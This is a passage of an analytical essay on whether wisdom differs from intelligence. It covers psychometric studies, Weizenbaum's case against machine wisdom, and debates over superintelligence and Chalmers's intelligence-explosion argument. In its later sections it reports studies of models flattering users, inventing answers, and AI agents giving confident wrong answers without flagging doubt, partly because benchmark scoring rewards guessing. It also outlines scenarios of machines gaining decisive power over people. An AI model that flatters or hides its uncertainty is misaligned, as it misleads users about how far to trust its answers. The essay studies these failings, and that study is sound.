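Both correlations for Webster's scale lost their significance once the researchers controlled for age. The one between Ardelt's scale and reasoning did not.

The low figures for the Berlin paradigm conflict less with the earlier study than they seem to. To save money, Glück and colleagues used one life problem instead of three and scored the answers of only about 90 people. In a sample that small, an observed correlation of 0.10 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.1 to 0.3.

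The nominees scored higher than the others on all four wisdom measures. They also had better vocabularies but were no better at pattern reasoning. When the researchers controlled for vocabulary and education, the nominees' lead on the Berlin paradigm shrank and was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance, while their lead on the questionnaires hardly changed. Some nominators barely knew the person they put forward, so a nomination is weak evidence of wisdom. Still, people do not seem to choose their wise acquaintances for their skill at pattern reasoning.

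Darboh, in *The Ontogenetic Course and Multicomponent Nature of Wise Reasoning*, combined 22 studies and found that wisdom was positively related to both fluid and crystallized intelligence, more robustly to crystallized. She found no overall link with memory, attention or executive function. This is hard to reconcile with the view that wisdom is just another product of g, because in process overlap theory executive processes limit performance on almost every mental test.

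In their meta-analysis, Dong and colleagues separated self-report measures of wisdom from performance measures. Scores on both kinds correlated with openness and well-being, but intelligence was not among the shared correlates. A single average correlation between wisdom and intelligence would therefore hide a difference between the two kinds of measure.

Correlations of this size allow for many clever people with little wisdom. If the scores follow a bell curve and the true correlation is 0.3, about one in four people two standard deviations above average in intelligence will be below average in wisdom. If the correlation is 0.2, about one in three will be.

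### Necessary but not sufficient

Many psychologists think that wisdom requires a certain amount of intelligence, but that plenty of people have that much and are not wise. A correlation coefficient is a poor test of this because it measures how closely wisdom and intelligence scores follow a straight line.

A graph can show each person as a dot, with intelligence along the bottom and wisdom up the side. If intelligence is necessary for wisdom but not sufficient, the top left corner will be empty, because nobody combines low intelligence with great wisdom, and the bottom right corner will contain many dots. The dots then form a rough triangle, so psychologists call the relationship "triangular".

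A triangular pattern of dots can produce quite a low correlation. If the dots are spread evenly over the half of a square below its diagonal, the correlation is 0.5. If only a smaller triangle in the top left corner is empty, with sides half as long as the square's, the correlation is about 0.23. So the low correlations in these studies are compatible with people needing some intelligence to be wise, if that requirement mainly affects people in the lower half of the intelligence range.

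*Necessary condition analysis*, a method that Jan Dul introduced in 2016, measures the empty corner. A computer draws a line along the upper left edge of the dots and calculates the fraction of the graph that lies above it, which is 0.5 for the large triangle and 0.125 for the small corner. To check whether the empty corner could be due to chance, the computer shuffles the wisdom scores among the participants many times and counts how often an empty corner at least as large appears.

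*Intelligence and wisdom* (Glück and Scherpf, 2022) reports two studies that used this method. In the first, 318 people in three age groups, from 15 to 70, took the Berlin test and tests of both kinds of intelligence. Crystallized intelligence was a necessary condition for wisdom in every age group. Fluid intelligence was necessary only among adolescents and younger adults, and only up to a certain level. Above that level, the highest wisdom scores did not rise with better reasoning.

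The second study included 155 people aged 23 to 90 and four measures of wisdom. Crystallized intelligence was again necessary but not sufficient for wisdom, though only on the performance measures. Questionnaire scores were unrelated to fluid intelligence and had a moderate, roughly linear relation to crystallized intelligence.

These results support the triangular hypothesis, but there are two problems. The first is that an ordinary correlation also thins out the top left corner, because people who score low on one test tend to score low on the other. The shuffling therefore shows only that the scores are related. The relationship is triangular only if the bottom right corner is noticeably fuller than the top left.

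A more serious problem is that the Berlin paradigm tests how well people talk. Someone with a small vocabulary will find it hard to discuss adolescence, values and uncertainty well enough to earn a 7, however sensibly they would treat the girl. Crystallized intelligence might therefore be necessary for a high score without being necessary for wisdom. The second study is consistent with this, because the requirement appeared when people had to produce an answer but not when they only had to tick boxes. But the questionnaires have faults too, so this doesn't prove that people can be wise without much intelligence. Researchers could test this explanation by watching how people with limited vocabularies handle real family conflicts.

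### Whether the tests measure one thing

The main objection to all these results is that the wisdom tests mostly correlate weakly with each other. Glück and Weststrate (2022), in *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant*, say that correlations between measures of wisdom tend to be no larger than 0.30. In the Austrian study, the Self-Transcendence Inventory correlated 0.50 with Webster's scale and 0.58 with Ardelt's, but the other four correlations were between 0.23 and 0.30. In ordinary intelligence batteries, even tests of different abilities correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average.

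Findings on wisdom and age show how much the choice of measure can matter. Glück and Weststrate list studies that found no relationship, a positive one, a negative one, a peak in midlife, and a dip in midlife.

Poor measurement could explain some of the low correlations. The *reliability* of a test is the share of the variation in its scores that is not random error. If a wisdom test with a reliability of 0.7 and an intelligence test with a reliability of 0.8 correlate at 0.20, Spearman's correction gives an estimate of the correlation without the error:

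0.20 ÷ √(0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 0.27

Correcting for measurement error makes little difference. For a true correlation of 0.9 to shrink to 0.20, the wisdom test's reliability would have to be about 0.06, which would make its scores almost pure noise. Glück and colleagues report far higher reliabilities, between 0.83 and 0.90 for the three questionnaires and 0.85 for the Berlin ratings. Measurement error also doesn't explain why the wisdom measures disagree. Ardelt's scale and the Berlin paradigm correlated at 0.25, and the correction raises this only to about 0.29.

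But a test can be reliable and still measure the wrong thing. Spearman's correction doesn't remove the effect of self-flattery, which can raise a person's score on every item of a questionnaire. The reliability of 0.85 reflects consistency among raters who read the same answer, so it doesn't show that the person would have done equally well with a different life problem.

Glück and colleagues ran a factor analysis on the parts of the four measures and found three factors. One consisted mainly of Webster's scale, one mainly of Ardelt's and one of the Berlin criteria. The factors correlated with each other at only 0.11 to 0.17. No general factor like g appeared, although the Self-Transcendence Inventory was related to all three. On this evidence, "wisdom" may name several qualities that have little to do with each other, perhaps including good judgment about other people's lives, insight into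 one's own, and compassion. If so, it makes no sense to ask how wisdom as a whole correlates with intelligence.

Glück and Weststrate reply with the Indian story of the blind men and the elephant. Each man touches a different part, so one thinks an elephant is like a tree trunk and another thinks it is like a snake. They argue that each research team has likewise measured a different part of wisdom.

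In the *integrative model*, wise behaviour in a hard situation requires two sets of qualities. The first is knowledge about life, metacognition and self-reflection. The second is curiosity about other views, concern for others, and control of one's emotions, and it determines how much people can use the first. A marriage counsellor may know a lot about quarrels but be too angry to use that knowledge in her own marriage. Her husband may be calm and kind but have no idea what to suggest.

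The model does not specify a formula, but multiplying a score for the head by a score for the heart is a simple way to picture it. Someone with 0.9 for the head and 0.3 for the heart gets 0.27, while someone with 0.6 for each gets 0.36, so the second person behaves more wisely despite the lower head score. A test of either half alone would then correlate only loosely with wise behaviour, and tests of different halves need not correlate with each other. The model would also explain why intelligence may be more closely related to performance on the Berlin paradigm, where participants are not angry, than to behaviour at home.

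This account is reasonable, but it makes the low correlations too easy to explain away. The story of the blind men assumes there is one elephant, but the correlations would be just as low if each man were touching a different animal. A better test would be whether head and heart together predict how people act in real conflicts, and whether each matters more when the other is strong. Existing data offer only a hint. Glück and colleagues interviewed their participants about a conflict and a difficult event in their own lives, and raters judged how wisely they spoke. Each of the four measures correlated with at least one of these ratings, at between about 0.2 and 0.3, but the raters were judging what people said about their behaviour, not the behaviour itself.

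### What a low correlation can settle

Gould's example of the turtle and Swiss cheese showed that two things can be highly correlated without being the same. Nor does a low correlation between two scores prove that they measure different qualities. For example, two tests of "command of English" might hardly correlate if one tested spelling and the other tested storytelling.

Correlations also depend on who takes the tests. Staudinger and colleagues deliberately recruited a mixed group, and the link with intelligence would probably have been weaker in a sample of professors. It would be stronger in a society that taught judgment only to its best pupils, although the word "wisdom" would mean the same thing in both cases.

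Whether wisdom and intelligence are different concepts is a philosophical question about what each requires. The test results are evidence of how often people have one without the other. If the Berlin paradigm measures even part of wisdom, many people with high intelligence scores fall short on that part, which supports the first premise of the argument from wisdom.

The results provide less evidence about its second step, that an increase in intelligence need not bring an increase in wisdom, because most of the studies compare different people at one time. They don't show whether a person who became more intelligent would also become wiser. To find out, researchers would have to follow people for years, as Kievit and colleagues did on a smaller scale for vocabulary and reasoning, and see whether those who gained most in intelligence also gained in wisdom.

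## Whether a machine could be wise

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that people should not give computers tasks that demand wisdom. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, one of the first chatbots. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist by spotting keywords and turning the user's words into questions. A complaint about "everybody" might produce a question about who in particular the user had in mind.

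*The Limits of Computation*, an article about the program and its legacy, quotes Weizenbaum as saying he was startled by how quickly and deeply people became emotionally involved with it. Others hailed it as the beginning of automated psychotherapy. Weizenbaum knew how little the program did, and his astonishment at this reception led him to write his book.

### Weizenbaum's argument

Weizenbaum rejected the idea that intelligence can be measured on a single scale. According to *Wisdom and Machines* (Angus, 1979), a review of his book, he argued that intelligence, like motion, is relative to a frame of reference. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to her seat but moving fast relative to the track, and neither description is more correct than the other. Similarly, the claim that a computer is more intelligent than a person is incomplete until someone says at what.

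Angus objects that Weizenbaum gives no basis for comparing one context with another. But the lack of such a basis may mean that intelligence is even less like a single quantity than Weizenbaum's comparison with speed implies. Physicists have a fixed rule for converting a speed from one frame of reference to another, while nobody has a rule for converting skill at chess into skill at nursing.

He allowed that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and might even get some of them right, but he thought they ought not to be given such tasks. His objection depends on a distinction between deciding and choosing. According to the Social Science Research Council's short page on the book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, deciding is a computational activity that can be programmed, while choosing is a product of judgment. A program might decide which prisoners to release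 by adding up points for age, offence and past convictions. A member of a parole board might notice that the points leave something out, such as the two years a prisoner spent nursing a dying cellmate, and would have to judge how much it should matter.

Weizenbaum concluded that, since nobody knew how to make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". The word "now" leaves open that someone might find a way. But he also wrote that computers reach even their correct decisions "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept", which rules it out for good. The permanent version of the argument runs roughly:

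1. Wisdom comes from living a human life.
2. Machines do not live one.
3. So machines cannot be wise.
4. Nobody should give a task that demands wisdom to something that is not wise.
5. So nobody should give such tasks to machines.

The first premise could mean that people usually become wise by living, or that nobody could become wise in any other way. Aristotle thought the young lacked enough experience to be practically wise. But some studies have found that wisdom increases with age, some that it decreases, and others no relationship, so living longer doesn't reliably make people wiser. People also learn from other people's lives. A priest with no children may give parents good advice because he has listened to hundreds of them.

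Some things may be harder to learn this way. A person who has never lost a parent can read a lot about grief and still say the wrong thing at a funeral. Mind Matters (2026), a commentary site, quotes Weizenbaum asking what it could mean to speak of risk, courage, trust or endurance in a machine. A chatbot that advises a woman to leave her job loses nothing if the advice is bad. If wisdom includes courage, as it seemed to for the colonel who thought his orders immoral, a machine with nothing to lose can't be fully wise. But having nothing to lose might help a machine if wisdom is only good judgment, since fear and self-interest distort people's judgment.

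The second premise is true in the obvious sense that machines have no childhood, never fall ill and don't raise children. But language models learn from an enormous amount of text by people who have done these things, so they get human experience second-hand, much as the priest does. The text is a biased sample of human life, because people leave out much that seems too obvious or too shameful to write down. Still, the conclusion that machines cannot be wise follows only if wisdom requires living a human life oneself. As Angus complains, Weizenbaum explains at length what is wrong with calculation but never says what judgment is. His case for this requirement is therefore weak, since it is hard to show that machines can't have judgment without saying what it is.

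The fourth premise has better support. Weizenbaum warned in 1972 that no human is any longer responsible for "what the machine says", which leaves people no basis for challenging it. A defendant sent to prison by a program can't hold the program responsible for the sentence. This is a good reason to keep people in charge of courts, even if the machine were wise. It is a weaker reason to keep machines from giving advice that people are free to ignore.

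### Wisdom as a way of handling intractable problems

In 2026 Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, a team of psychologists and AI researchers, offered the kind of positive account that Angus had found missing. Their paper, *Imagining and building wise machines*, defines wisdom as a set of abilities for solving *intractable* problems, those that analytic techniques such as optimisation can't handle. Igor Grossmann, a co-author, uses newspaper disputes and letters to advice columns in his tests of wise reasoning.

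To optimise, one lists the possible outcomes of each option, multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. For instance, a bet with a 70% chance of winning £100 and a 30% chance of losing £50 is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 50 = £55 on average. Johnson and colleagues name seven kinds of problem for which this procedure breaks down:

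| Kind of problem | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Incommensurable** | A common scale for the values at stake | Weighing a fair share of an inheritance against peace with a brother |
| **Transformative** | Stable preferences, because the outcome may change them | Deciding whether to have a child |
| **Radically uncertain** | A full list of outcomes | Choosing a career that should last forty years |
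| **Chaotic** | Predictability, because tiny differences at the start grow | Picking a dry day for a wedding next summer |
| **Nonstationary** | A pattern that stays the same | Ordering stock while fashions keep changing |
| **Out of distribution** | Similar past cases | Treating symptoms a doctor has never seen |
| **Computationally explosive** | Enough computing power | Finding the perfect move early in a game of chess |

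People cope with such problems using strategies at two levels. *Object-level strategies* produce possible answers. They include rules of thumb, such as "avoid the worst case", and stories about how a situation arose and where it might lead. They also include formal tools, such as a score for a patient's risk of a heart attack. Rules of thumb can do better than a complicated analysis when information is scarce, because they rely on a few important facts and are less likely to be misled by chance patterns in the data.

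But these strategies often conflict. "Look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" are both sensible, but one can't tell from either proverb when to follow the other. *Metacognitive strategies* manage the object-level ones. Johnson and colleagues list six: intellectual humility, considering different ways a situation could unfold, noticing what makes a case unusual, deferring to people who know more, seeking other perspectives, and balancing different people's interests.

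Their example is Daphne, a world-class cardiologist who realises that she does not understand a patient's symptoms. She consults a junior colleague who knows more about the patient's history, considers whether anything about this patient makes his expertise less relevant, and finally adopts his view. Metacognitive strategies like hers contribute to three control processes:

- *Input-seeking* obtains the information that a strategy needs. Daphne's risk score is of little use if she lacks part of the patient's history, so she asks her colleague.
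- *Conflict resolution* selects a strategy when several disagree. "Trust your judgment" would have Daphne overrule her colleague, and "trust knowledgeable experts" would have her listen to him.
- *Outcome monitoring* checks whether the result makes sense. If her colleague's plan included a drug to which the patient was allergic, Daphne should reject it, however well he knew the case.

This account doesn't define wisdom as requiring a human life. Johnson and colleagues suspect that people acquire object-level strategies mainly through experience and teaching, while metacognitive abilities are mainly a product of evolution. If so, the part of wisdom that people get from living is the part a machine could most easily get from text, such as proverbs and stories. The abilities machines lack would mostly be ones that evolution built into the brain. This is almost the reverse of Weizenbaum's view.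 The division is only a starting assumption, though, and Johnson and colleagues accept that culture and self-reflection also shape metacognition.

They do give Weizenbaum some support when they discuss cooperation. People keep promises partly because they would feel guilt or shame if they broke them, and others know this and so trust them. An AI system might not share these emotions, so people would need some other reason to rely on its promises.

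The account is weakest on whether wisdom requires good ends. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that most psychological models of wisdom also include concern for others. They suggest that working for the common good may often be the best strategy even for a selfish agent, if it deals with the same partners repeatedly or has a reputation to protect. But that gives a selfish agent little reason to be kind to a stranger it will never meet again when nobody is watching. They also leave open whether someone could turn wise AI to malicious ends. Aristotle would have said this is impossible, because he thought wisdom requires good ends. He would have called a machine that used its skill for bad ends merely clever, even if it met Johnson and colleagues' definition of wisdom.

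### Why machine wisdom is hard to test

Johnson and colleagues think metacognition is the weak point of current AI. Language models have some of it. For instance, they can sort mathematical problems by the method that solves them and, on easier problems, judge whether a step went in the right direction. But they often invent an answer when they should say they don't know, and they are poor at judging their own abilities and the strength of their evidence.

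Part of the reason may be that training typically rewards a model's output and not the reasoning behind it. A model could learn to imitate a wise person's decisions without using any of the strategies that led to them. Johnson and colleagues suggest asking a model for both its strategy and its answer, and rewarding it only when both are right.

The proposed benchmark would begin with tests of wise reasoning in people. Researchers would write new, detailed versions of the dilemmas in those tests, and human raters would score the models' answers against set criteria. Other models could do the scoring if their scores agreed with one another. The benchmark should also include situations that an AI system might itself face, such as an ethically debatable request.

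Testing a model for wisdom is difficult. The right response depends on the details, so each dilemma needs almost as much context as a real situation. The published tests are probably in the models' training data, and changing the names would not be enough to make them new. Raters also have to judge how a model reached its answer, but the reasoning a model writes out does not always match the process that produced the answer. They could give a model a high mark for a humble-sounding explanation that had no effect on its choice.

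Existing benchmarks of metacognition mostly test *calibration*, or whether confidence matches accuracy. If a well-calibrated model is 80% confident in each of a hundred answers, about 80 should be right. Calibration is much easier to score, but it works best for questions with a known answer, unlike the question of whether to reconcile with a brother. Johnson and colleagues conclude that no benchmark can replace real-world experience with these systems, and that people should therefore introduce them slowly.

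Sounding wise, judging a case wisely and acting wisely are different achievements. A columnist might write well about patience but misjudge a friend's marriage and be rude to waiters. Tests of human wisdom also mostly measure what people say, but training can make a model's answers sound better to raters without improving its judgment or actions.

### Advice that people rate highly

In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared advice from people with advice from two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5. They took 50 posts from a Reddit forum where users ask for help with self-discipline. For each post they collected the top-voted comment, another highly rated comment and a reply from each model. The 161 raters had jobs that involve giving advice, such as teaching, counselling, personal training and human resources. Kumar and colleagues call them experts, but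 admit that the word may not strictly apply. The raters did not know where each reply came from.

The raters preferred both models' replies to both human comments. They found the models' advice clearer, more supportive, better suited to the person and more likely to work, and the models' lead grew when the raters ranked the replies by long-term benefit. Because the forum posts might have been in the models' training data, the researchers repeated part of the comparison with 20 newer posts. GPT-4o's replies again beat the top-voted comments, but this time the raters were three of the study's own authors.

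Raters scored GPT-4o slightly better than GPT-5 on everything except sycophancy, the tendency to please someone at the expense of objective guidance. Kumar and colleagues infer that progress on general benchmarks need not make a model better at giving advice. This fits the second step of the argument from wisdom, that becoming more intelligent need not make something wiser. But the raters' rankings of the two models did not differ significantly. The results are better evidence that GPT-5's advantage on benchmarks made no visible difference to its advice here than that GPT-4o was the better adviser.

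Length and polish may explain part of the models' lead over people. In a second study, 49 more raters compared edited versions of the advice for 25 of the posts. The original top comments averaged 113 words, and GPT-4o's replies averaged 191. A language model filled gaps in the human comments, with instructions to keep the writer's voice and message, and their average length rose to 317 words. Raters ranked these edited human comments best overall, but preferred edited versions of GPT-4o's advice when they thought about long-term benefit.

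The study by Kumar and colleagues is good evidence that models can write advice people find wise, but weak evidence that the advice is wise, because the raters judged how good it looked and nobody followed it to see whether it worked. A stranger's blunt "go to bed earlier" might help more than a well-organised plan that the reader soon abandons. In 2025 Lennart Luettgau and colleagues reported that people readily follow personal advice from AI, but that it does not improve their well-being.

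### Humility on a questionnaire and in decisions

*Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues, August 2026) examines both models' descriptions of themselves and their judgments of cases. It compares seven models with 18 physicians and 17 psychologists. All of them read fictional descriptions of people with conditions such as autism, ADHD and dyslexia, rated how well each person functioned, and then answered a question that Polish disability boards use to decide whether someone needs constant or long-term care.

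The participants also filled in a nine-item questionnaire on intellectual humility, with possible scores from 9 to 45. The models averaged 41.4 and the human experts 29.0.

Neither the experts' nor the models' assessments of how well people function were significantly related to their decisions about whether those people need care, though one would expect them to be. Higher humility scores also did not go with more consistent judgments. Among the models, this result is not very informative because their humility scores varied too little to correlate much with anything. The experts' scores varied about four times as much, but with only 35 experts, the study could easily have missed a modest link.

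The high humility scores are probably weak evidence of humility. Wodziński and colleagues suspect that they reflect sycophancy and training that teaches models to sound modest. A model may agree with "I may be wrong" only because it has learned that people like this answer, whereas a person who agrees is at least describing experience from a lifetime of arguments.

Psychologists granted care more often than physicians did, and the models granted it about as often as physicians. The interviews suggest this was because physicians mostly took "basic life needs" to mean eating, washing, dressing and moving about, while psychologists usually included communication and relationships. Most models used the narrower meaning. A psychologist might therefore grant care to a boy who can dress himself but cannot tell anyone that he is in pain, while a model might not. Choosing between these definitions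 requires judgment about what people need for a decent life, which a model can lack even if its tone is humble.

### Humility in AI agents

An AI *agent* is a model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as web search. Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, a study from October 2026, examined what agents do when they find information that conflicts with what the model already "believes", or when two sources contradict each other. This is closer to conduct, because the researchers scored what an agent did during the task as well as its final answer. They looked for three behaviours:

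- *identify*: the agent recognises the conflict while it works;
- *solve*: having recognised it, the agent makes a new attempt to settle it, such as another search;
- *escalate*: if its final answer is wrong, the agent at least tells the user that it is uncertain.

The first often occurred without the last two. Claude Code, an agent from Anthropic, scored 90% for recognising conflicts on one set of difficult web searches, but it often expressed no doubt when its answers were wrong. This is like Daphne noticing that she did not understand the symptoms and then writing down a confident diagnosis. Across the combinations of agent and task, those with higher accuracy tended to escalate less, and the fitted escalation rate fell from about 38% at the lowest accuracy to under 10% at the highest.

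The study covered only five combinations of agent and model, and the tasks differed in difficulty, so the trend is tentative. It also doesn't show that becoming more accurate makes an agent less humble, because the few mistakes a more accurate agent still makes may be the ones that look most convincing.

Sun and colleagues offer a plausible explanation based on how developers score models. Many benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right therefore scores 0.2 points on average by guessing and none by admitting doubt. If benchmarks deducted a quarter of a point for each wrong answer, the same guess would average 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0 points, and a model with a lower chance of being right would score better by answering "I don't know".

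The researchers then added a short instruction asking agents to consider other readings of the evidence and name unresolved conflicts. The models could evidently express doubt when asked. On one set of questions, the escalation rate of an agent running GPT-5 rose from 1.6% to 60.7%, but its accuracy fell from 30.1% to 23.2%. In most other combinations, agents also escalated more and became less accurate.

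It is less clear whether the instruction made them wiser, because the escalation rate covers only wrong answers. An agent that added "I may be wrong" to every answer would score 100%, and its user would not know which answers to check. Daphne's consultation was wise because she had a particular reason to doubt herself about that patient. Consulting a colleague about every patient would not make her better at recognising the cases she did not understand.

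## What the objections imply for claims that machines will surpass humans

At his talks, people most often ask the technology writer Kevin Kelly whether AI will become so much smarter than us that it takes all our jobs and drives us extinct. His answer, in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), is that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. In outline, he argues:

1. Intelligence has many dimensions.
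2. So nobody can put all minds in order on a single line.
3. So "smarter than humans" means nothing.

Kelly says there is no scientific evidence for any ranking of a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do. He also compares the ladder of intelligence to the old idea of a ladder of evolution. Bacteria have been evolving for as long as humans have, so in his view neither is "more evolved". This comparison is less helpful, because species that have evolved for equally long can still differ greatly in ability, as cheetahs and tortoises do in speed.

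Even if no single measure captures intelligence, it can still make sense to call a machine smarter than humans. In Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Ed Felten uses baseball as an example. Playing centre field takes several skills, including running, throwing, hitting accurately and hitting with power. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than Felten at each of them, and so is a better centre fielder than he is, however much each skill counts. Similarly, a machine that did better than people on every dimension of intelligence would clearly be smarter than them.

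A reader of Felten's post objected that we know which skills make up centre fielding but understand intelligence less well. That is a fair point against anyone who claims to have a complete list of the skills that make up intelligence. But people can agree that a machine has overtaken them at writing software, diagnosing illness and proving theorems without agreeing on what else intelligence includes.

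Kelly also predicts that machines will exceed us in many dimensions, but that "no one entity will do all we do better". Felten's example doesn't affect this prediction. Kelly notes that after two hundred years of industry, machines as a class can outrun, outlift and outcut any person, but no single machine can beat an average person at everything physical. He reasons that engineering always involves trade-offs, so a general-purpose mind can't match specialised ones at their own tasks.

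The trade-off between generality and specialised skill may well be real, but a general machine could still surpass people, because people are not the best possible specialists at anything. The scissors on a pocket knife cut cloth worse than a tailor's scissors but better than fingers do. A general system can also hand a task to a specialised program, as a person does with a calculator. And machines can take people's jobs without matching all their abilities, as excavators replaced most people with shovels even though no excavator can climb a ladder.

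Felten, by contrast, thinks machines will almost certainly surpass us eventually. Because intelligence has many dimensions, he expects this to happen gradually, on more and more of them, so there would be no single moment when Bostrom's train passed Humanville Station.

### Supersized machines

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017) is a parody dated the day before April Fools' Day. It gives seven arguments that no machine will ever be larger than a human. One is Kelly's argument with "large" in place of "smart". In this version, "human-level largeness" could refer to height, volume or weight, which all vary among people, or to any of infinitely many other measures of size, so any future machine will surely be larger than humans on some measures and smaller on others.

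A cargo ship is larger than a person, even though size can be measured in many ways. The parody therefore refutes the inference from "there are many measures" to "the comparison is meaningless", but it doesn't show that every comparison has an answer. A hundred metres of fishing line is much longer than a person but weighs only a few grams, so asking which is larger seems pointless. Asking whether a machine is more intelligent than a person might be similarly pointless if the machine excelled at some tasks and failed at others.

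Measures of size also agree for reasons that may not apply to minds. If an object doubles in length and keeps its shape, it has four times the surface area and eight times the volume. Geometry does not guarantee that a system twice as skilled at mathematics will be any better at comforting a child. Language models' benchmark scores are correlated, which is evidence that some abilities rise together, but not that all of them do.

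*Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, a 2025 blog post, quotes the parody with approval and calls the objection that intelligence has many dimensions a quibble. It would count AI as human-level once people can no longer find ways in which it is less capable than they are. The post concedes that adult humans are probably not smarter than chimpanzees in every way. But humans can irrigate deserts and eradicate diseases, and chimpanzees survive because humans let them. If so, one mind can have decisive power over another without being smarter in every way.

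### Davis's criticism of Bostrom

In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review of Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticises three assumptions he finds there: that intelligence is a one-dimensional quantity, that a large gain in intelligence brings a correspondingly large gain in power, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be virtually omnipotent.

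Davis expects Bostrom to answer that the single dimension is only a simplification. But Davis thinks parts of Bostrom's argument depend on it, especially the claim that machines would go quickly from human to superhuman intelligence. Bostrom borrows a comparison from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which the gap between Einstein and a village idiot is tiny compared with the gap between a man and a mouse. If intelligence lies on a single line, this suggests that machines would cross the smaller gap quickly. Davis replies that we know less about what made Einstein exceptional than about the thinking all people share, because ability like Einstein's is so much rarer, so engineers could take a long time to close even that small gap.

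The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, answered Davis in 2015. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* points out that Bostrom offers his equations only as illustrations and says one could instead represent a mind as a profile of many abilities. Bostrom also says that if we learned some future AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do, since it might only have tricks for solving IQ questions. This is a good defence of Bostrom against the charge that he believes in a single score, but a weaker defence of his view that the change would be fast, since a profile of abilities doesn't show how quickly they would improve.

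Davis and MIRI also disagree about how much thinking faster matters. Davis says it only saves time, because a slower machine could do the same things eventually. MIRI replies that saving time is what matters. A scientist who thought a million times faster than a human could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour.

But much of science depends on physical experiments as well as thinking. Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Cells take days or months to grow, and physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about some particles without a collider. If a piece of research takes ten days of thought and twenty days of waiting for a culture to grow, thinking a million times faster only cuts the total from thirty days to about twenty. MIRI accepts that building an accelerator might limit progress more than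 thinking speed does. The advantage of faster thinking would then be enormous in fields such as mathematics and programming, where researchers need few physical experiments, and much smaller in fields such as medicine.

### What different predictions require

People who say machines will surpass humans may be predicting different things, and the argument from many capacities affects some of these predictions much more than others.

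| Prediction | What it requires | Effect of the argument from many capacities |
|---|---|---|
| **Machines will be a thousand times as intelligent as people** | A score with meaningful units | Very damaging, since nobody has such a score |
| **Machines will reach the human level in a certain year** | Weights for setting strengths against weaknesses | Damaging if reasonable weights give very different years |
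| **Machines will greatly exceed people in virtually all domains** | A comparison in each domain | Damaging only if machines keep many important gaps |
| **Machines will exceed people in a few decisive domains, such as AI research** | A comparison in those domains, and a reason to think they are decisive | Damaging only if success there doesn't bring much else |

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) calls intelligence multidimensional. He counts a change as an increase in intelligence only if the new mind dominates the old one, meaning it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. This rule avoids a total score, so it needs no weights for the different dimensions, but it can't rank a new system that is better than the old one at programming and slightly worse at explaining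 itself.

The fear that machines will take control may not depend on machines first surpassing humans broadly. The important question is whether they could become good enough at a few things, such as designing better machines, to gain the rest.

### Chalmers's argument without intelligence

The philosopher David Chalmers worked out an argument of this kind. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, begins with Good's intelligence explosion and admits that it assumes we can compare the intelligence of different systems. He then restates it for readers who reject that assumption, with two specific capacities in place of intelligence:

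1. There is a capacity G that amplifies itself. People can build systems with more of it than they have, those systems can build others with still more, and each gain in G brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to create systems with G.
2. G is correlated with another capacity, H, which we care about. For any level of H, some level of G is high enough to guarantee it.
3. So, unless something prevents it, both G and H will rise far above human levels.

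His example of G is programming ability, and H might be some kind of reasoning. Things that could prevent the rise include disasters, laws against it, and machines that can build successors but don't want to.

If each generation of machines has 10% more of G than the last, G passes a hundred times its starting value in the 49th generation. But Chalmers also considers a series in which the gains shrink, with a gain of 10% leading to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. In that case G never rises more than about 21% above its starting value. He regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of this type, but thinks it plausible that improvements in design ability would bring proportionate further improvements.

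Replacing intelligence with programming ability doesn't fully solve the problem of scale. "Ten per cent more programming ability" is hardly clearer than "ten per cent more intelligence", and Chalmers acknowledges that a version of the argument that works on one scale will almost certainly fail on some rescaling of it. One can avoid this by asking whether each generation can build programs that the previous one couldn't. Answering that requires no units, but it doesn't show how fast the explosion would be.

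A critic can still use the argument from many capacities against both premises. Against the first, the critic can say that designing AI itself takes several abilities, such as choosing a promising question, writing the code, and noticing that a result is too good to be true. If a machine improves at writing code but not at choosing questions, the weakest skill may hold back the rest, as executive processes do in Kovacs and Conway's theory of human test scores. A machine would then amplify itself only if all the necessary abilities improved together.

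The second premise is more open to these objections because it claims that design ability correlates with other abilities. Chalmers calls this a substantive open question. He finds the correlation more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy, and suggests that intelligence might correlate well with an ability to calculate and less well with wisdom. The strong general factor among today's language models gives the premise some support, but that factor has several possible causes, and nobody has observed what happens to other abilities when machines improve themselves mainly at programming.

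He has a good reply to part of this. G doesn't have to correlate with H in the same system, as long as it correlates with the ability to build systems that have H. A master programmer who can't play chess can write a program that plays it brilliantly. So a machine that was superb at design and poor at everything else might still build many other machines that were good at the rest.

To build a system with some ability, however, a designer has to know when the system is getting better at it. A program can check a proof in seconds, so a machine can practise proofs millions of times without help. The effects of advice about a marriage may take twenty years to appear, and people who see them may still disagree about whether the advice was good. MIRI makes a similar point about ethics, where progress is much harder to observe than on visual puzzles. If this is right, machines in an intelligence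 explosion would gain the abilities they can test easily long before they gained wisdom, and they might never gain it.

### How uneven current systems are

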